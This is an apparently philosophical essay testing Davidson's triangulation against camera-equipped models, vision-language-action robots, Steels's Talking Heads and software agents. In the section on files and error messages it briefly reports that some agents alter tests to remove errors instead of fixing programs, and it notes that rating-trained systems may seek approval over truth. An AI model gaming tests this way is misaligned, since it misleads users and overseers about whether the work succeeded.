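In 1990 Davidson wanted Turing's interrogator to watch a machine deal with objects she could see too, and to talk to it about them. Engineers now build language models into robots with cameras and arms, so people can try something close to this in an ordinary kitchen. A model that receives pictures but can't move shows most clearly what a camera adds.

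### A picture of a cup

Suppose a user sends an image-and-text model a photograph of a chipped cup. The camera recorded light from the cup as numbers, and software turned those numbers into vectors. If the chip had been on the other side of the rim, the vectors would have been different, and the model's answer about where the chip is might have been different too. A written description can also depend causally on a particular cup, but only through what the writer noticed.

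However, the photograph records a single moment. If someone has since smashed the cup, the model still receives a picture of it from before, and it can't turn the cup round to look for a second chip. A person looking at the same photograph can't turn the cup round either, and she can certainly think about it. But she has handled other cups, whereas the model's training connected the word "cup" only with text and with how cups look in pictures.

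When a system has a live link to the cup, its input changes as the cup changes. A security camera pointed at the table would provide such a link. A robot can also move its camera or pick up the cup, which can give it evidence that it was wrong. In Ludwig's example, someone mistakes a withered tree for a man and discovers the mistake by walking closer. A robot could do the same.

### From an instruction to a movement

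Many current robots use a vision-language-action model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train these models on sequences of language, images and robot actions, and that the models output commands for steering a robot, as though commands were one more language. A robot that is told to put a cup in the sink works roughly like this:

1. A camera takes a picture of the table, and software turns the picture and the instruction into vectors.
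2. The network computes a short movement, such as a few centimetres down and to the left with the gripper open.
3. The motors carry out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

If the cup slides, the next picture shows it in its new place, and the network can change the arm's direction.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports impressive results in situations absent from training, but says that new combinations of scenes, objects and actions are the hardest for these models. *APT* (2026) cites benchmark studies in which most models treated an instruction as a label for a task rather than a description of what to do. These models did well on instructions from their training and badly on new objects, new skills or new combinations. The codes on a jukebox are labels of this kind. Pressing B7 plays a particular song, but the code doesn't show how to request the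 same song by another singer.

An experiment in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that a robot can completely ignore its instructions. The robot started each attempt facing the same arrangement of four objects and was given one of six tasks, four of picking something up and two of stacking. Since the starting scene never changed, only the instruction indicated which task to do. The VLA-Adapter model made the same motion whatever the instruction was, and never succeeded. A modified version succeeded in 50% of attempts with the standard instructions and 40% with paraphrases absent from its training. This was a small pilot, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast shows that the modification made the robot's actions depend on the instructions.

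The likely cause of such failures is that a training scene often reveals what the robot should do, so the network can learn to move correctly without using the words. *APT* describes a method, BayesVLA, that separates the influence of the scene from that of the instruction. By Bayes' rule:

P(movement | scene, words) ∝ P(movement | scene) × P(words | scene, movement)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that in 90% of training examples with two cups on a table, the arm went to the left cup. Someone now says "Take the one on the right", and these words have a probability of 0.95 if the reach is to the right and 0.05 if it is to the left. The left cup scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the right cup scores 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the robot should go right with a probability of about 68%. A network that ignored the words would still go left 90% of the time.

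### "Not that one"

Imagine a robot that does use the words it hears. A blue cup and a white cup stand on a table, and Ann asks the robot for her cup. It reaches for the blue one. When she says "Not that one", it stops and picks up the white one.

Light from the blue cup reaches both Ann's eyes and the robot's camera, so they have a common cause in front of them. Ann responds to the cup and also to the moving arm, from which she can see which cup the robot is about to take. The robot responds to the cup and then to Ann. She doesn't name a cup, so the robot has to combine her words with where its own arm was heading. So all three sides of Davidson's triangle seem to be present, although Ludwig could point out that the lamp above the table is also a common cause.

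It is less clear whether the robot has the other beliefs that a belief about a cup requires. Ann could test for them by checking whether it carries a full cup upright and whether it tries to pour tea into one that is upside down. A robot for which "cup" is only a label would do badly on these tests.

The robot's history is also open to dispute. A new robot that has never encountered a cup may have weights trained on thousands of demonstrations with other robots. This case falls between Davidson's machine that had never encountered a dog and his deliberate copy of a person, and he gave no rule for deciding it.

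The greatest doubt is whether the robot understands error. "Not that one" may only have lowered the blue cup's score until the white cup's was higher. The robot may also have represented both cups correctly and been wrong only about which one to fetch. Correcting a descriptive thought, one about how things are, would be more like saying "That isn't a cup, it's a candle holder".

Marrone (2020), in *Belief, Animals, Robots*, thinks that Davidson asks for too much here. In one example, a dog chases a remote-controlled toy that it has mistaken for a cat. When the toy turns out not to be a cat, the dog changes its behaviour towards the toy and other things around it. Marrone says that the dog had a belief that proved inadequate, even if it has no concept of belief. But Marrone also denies that learning and telling things apart are enough for thought, because translation programs and face-recognition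 systems do both. The example is persuasive because the dog's behaviour changes towards more than the toy, and nothing comparable happens when the robot merely takes the other cup.

### Triangulation by degrees

Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, proposes that triangulation with machines comes in degrees. It depends centrally on what Quandt calls convergent cause, in which each partner responds both to an object and to the other partner's response to it. Quandt pictures a triangle that slides forward as the exchange becomes richer, from animals that react to each other without language to people who talk. Quandt calls a machine that responds to objects and to people only separately a "solitaire" and places it outside the triangle. VLA-Adapter was a solitaire in the experiment with four objects, because its arm responded to the scene and never to the request, while Ann's robot is further forward.

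This fits Davidson's remark that thought is best treated as a matter of degree, and it gives engineers something to improve. But Quandt still treats language as the threshold at which trained responses become thoughts, so a robot could get steadily closer to thinking without having any thoughts.

Quandt suggests measuring a machine's progress by how far people presume that it intends something, since people tend to presume this until the machine's behaviour stops making sense. This measure can mislead. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) described Cog, a robot whose builders hoped it would develop as an infant does. Its camera eyes turned to anyone who entered the room and followed them. Dennett reported that people found this unsettling even when they knew the eyes were "unseeing". He thought that following another's gaze helps make shared attention possible, which helps children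 learn to talk. But Cog seemed attentive before it could share attention with anyone. Ann's reaction to her robot is therefore weak evidence about the robot. By Quandt's own definition, the robot must also respond to her reaction, and researchers can measure that directly.

The philosopher Tyler Burge raises a different objection, which Quandt discusses. Burge holds that perception can determine which object a creature is responding to without language. If he is right, a robot with good enough vision would not need Ann to represent the cup. Quandt answers that perception alone can't be true or false, because truth requires an outside standard and the idea of misapplying a concept. Anyone who accepts Millikan's theory will reject that answer. On her view the standard can come from what a state is for, and tea spilling over the table is outside the robot's head, just as Ann is.

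### Words that machines invented

Unlike Ann's robot, which learned its words from people, the machines in the Belgian researcher Luc Steels's Talking Heads experiments, which began in 1999, made up their own. Pairs of movable cameras faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it, and software agents took turns controlling the cameras and playing a guessing game.

The agent acting as speaker chose one shape and looked for a feature that set it apart from the others in view, such as being on the left or being large. It produced a word for that feature, inventing one if it had none. The hearer guessed which shape the speaker meant and pointed to it. If the guess was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right shape. Both agents then strengthened or weakened their links between words and features. The programmers supplied the rules of the game and the features the agents could measure, but not the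 vocabulary. After many games, the agents had largely settled on shared words.

These agents had shared objects, partners and corrections, yet few people would say that they had thoughts. That supports Davidson's view that triangulation is not sufficient for thought. The aspect problem also arose in these experiments. If the shape on the left was also the largest, one agent could use a word for "left" and its partner could take it to mean "large", and they would still succeed at the game. The difference showed only when a later scene had a small shape on the left. So a partner helped to settle which aspect a word referred to, but only when the scene also changed.

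However, the agents' corrections were about words. An agent that pointed to the wrong shape had misjudged which shape its partner's word referred to, not any shape's size or position. Even a perfect record at the game would not show that an agent could find out it was wrong about the whiteboard.

### Files and error messages

A software agent can find out that it was wrong even if it has no camera. Suppose a café owner asks one to repair a program that adds up her receipts. It changes a line and reports that the program now works. It then runs the program and gets an error message, because there is no file called "receipts". It withdraws its claim, lists the contents of the folder, finds a file called "reciepts", corrects the name and runs the program again.

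An agent's work with files seems to count as contact with a world. A file is a physical pattern on a disk, and whether it exists does not depend on what the agent says. The agent can act on the file and receive the result, so the causal link is ongoing. The owner can open the same folder and say, "Not that file, the one from May." The agent receives the folder as tokens while she sees it on a screen, but Davidson did not require them to have the same senses.

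But the agent has causal contact only with the files. If a waiter typed "3 coffees" when he had sold four, the program will still run without errors, and nothing will show the agent that the total is wrong. Working with the file might allow the agent to have thoughts about it, but something else would have to make any of its thoughts be about coffee, perhaps its use of words borrowed from people. An accountant who never visits the café also depends on the waiter's figures, but she has drunk coffee, so what she means by "coffee" doesn't depend on them.

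A sceptic will say that an error message is only more text, and that an agent's reply "I was mistaken" is just a familiar way to continue it. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a false message that a file is missing. If the agent treated the message as evidence about the folder, it would look inside, find the file and conclude that the message was wrong. If it merely continued the text in a familiar way, it would apologise and create a second file.

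Some agents change a test to remove an error message instead of repairing the program. This may prove that they don't care whether the program works. But a pupil who alters her own marks usually knows which answers were wrong, and similarly, changing the test doesn't prove that an agent has no beliefs about the program.

### Conversation without a cup

Most people meet these models in conversation, with no object in view. Akoğlan argues that we can't tell from such conversations whether a model thinks, which is a weaker claim than that it doesn't. Typed conversation can mislead even experts. In a 1979 trial that Akoğlan describes, five psychiatrists questioned both a person and PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Only one identified both correctly, and two thought that the person was a program as well. Akoğlan suggests that a robot with senses, or a model that combines language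 with other abilities, might one day provide the missing evidence, as long as people can also observe the reasoning behind its words. That condition goes beyond Davidson, who did not ask the interrogator to look inside the machine.

Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses a different part of Davidson's work to respond to Beatrice Fazi, who had argued that a language model builds a self-contained world, separate from the one people talk about. Davidson thought we could make no sense of a language wholly untranslatable into ours, because we would have no reason to call it a language. He also thought that disagreement needs a background of agreement. Denson applies both points to chatbots. When a chatbot refers to a book that doesn't exist, we notice the mistake because we take most of its other sentences to be about the same books and people that we talk about. Denson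 concludes that its words concern our world, without assuming that the model believes them.

This is a good argument against separate worlds, but it doesn't show that the model is a second speaker. An encyclopedia is also mostly right about our world, and we find its mistakes the same way. Davidson required a thinker to interpret others as well as be interpretable.

Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, asks how much interpreting a model could do without any intentions. The main example is one of Davidson's favourites, Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century play who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. For Davidson, her words mean what she intends them to mean if her hearers understand her that way. Koťátko describes how a model could arrive at the same interpretation:

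- It registers that "derangement" and "epitaphs" are very unlikely words at this point in a conversation about a poem.
- It finds words that would be likely there, and picks those most similar to the ones she used.
- It replies to the repaired sentence, for example by asking which epithet she likes best.

No step in this procedure refers to what Mrs Malaprop intended. Koťátko adds that people often talk in a similarly automatic way, saying whatever usually gets a good response, and that anyone who calls a model a parrot should be ready to describe people that way too. If so, intentions can't distinguish all human conversation from everything models do.

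That conclusion is right about single remarks, but it damages Davidson's position less than it seems to. Someone who chats automatically about the weather can still stop, look out of the window and take back what she said. Her automatic remarks come from someone who has beliefs about rain. People disagree about whether a model has anything comparable behind its fluent replies.

Koťátko also predicts that everyday usage will settle whether AI systems make assertions, since people don't defer to experts about the word "assertion" as they do about "arthritis". If people come to treat AI answers as assertions, arguing with them and accepting corrections, then philosophers who object will be objecting to ordinary language. The word may well come to be used this way, but Davidson's worry about the heat-seeking missile would remain, because a whole community could find it convenient to talk about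 a machine's beliefs and still be wrong about them.

### Are ratings a kind of correction?

When people rank a model's answers during training, their approval makes some responses more likely, much as the teacher's smile did when the child said "table". So working by reward doesn't disqualify the ratings.

Unlike a text-only model, the child can see both the table and the teacher, and in time can connect the smile with the table. A rater may check a kettle before approving an answer about kettles, but the model never encounters that kettle. The approval reaches the model only as a change to its weights, not as something a person did. Davidson's triangle also requires the learner to respond to the other person's response, and the model has no opportunity to do so. Koťátko describes the result as a system set up to obtain approving reactions, and a system could be very good at that without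 distinguishing approval from truth.

A user who types "No, Canberra is the capital" comes closer to being a second speaker, because the model receives her words and can answer or dispute them. But the correction is usually lost when the conversation ends, unless another program stores it. Ann's robot could combine the advantages of both kinds of correction. If it remembers tomorrow which cup is hers, her remark will have had a lasting effect as well as being part of an exchange about an object in front of them both.

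### Observations that would decide

Suppose one person says that Ann's robot only follows cues, and another says that it understands that it can be wrong. They would expect different things in situations like these:

| Situation | A robot that follows cues | A robot that understands error |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has the right cup, but Ann's name is on the side she can't see, and she says "Not that one" | Puts the cup back | Turns the cup round to show her the name |
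| Two cups are on the table, a box hides one of them from Ann, and she asks for "the cup" | Reaches for either cup | Reaches for the cup she can see |
| Ann tells the robot that one of the "cups" is a candle holder | Stops bringing it to her | Also leaves it out when counting the cups, and no longer pours tea into it |

Engineers could train a robot to do any one of these things by rote, so the situations would have to be new to it. Researchers should also change only one thing at a time, as in the experiment with four objects. For example, they could move only the box and keep the cups and the words the same. If the robot's choice changed with what Ann could see, it would be taking her view of the cup into account.

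Success would be evidence that the robot grasps error, but not that it needed Ann to acquire that grasp. Testing Davidson's disagreement with the causal theorists would require a robot that has learned alone, from spilled tea and broken china, with no human text or demonstrations in its training. If such a robot went back to check a cup it had misidentified, and then revised its other expectations about that cup, this would cast serious doubt on Verheggen's claim about solitary creatures. Davidson's claim would look much stronger if solitary robots kept failing where robots raised with partners succeeded. Quandt similarly accepts that researchers may rightly discard triangulation if designs based on rival theories that reduce thought to simpler parts succeed widely and repeatedly.

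None of these tests can settle whether a thinker needs a past, because a brand-new copy of a robot that passes would also turn the cup round for Ann.
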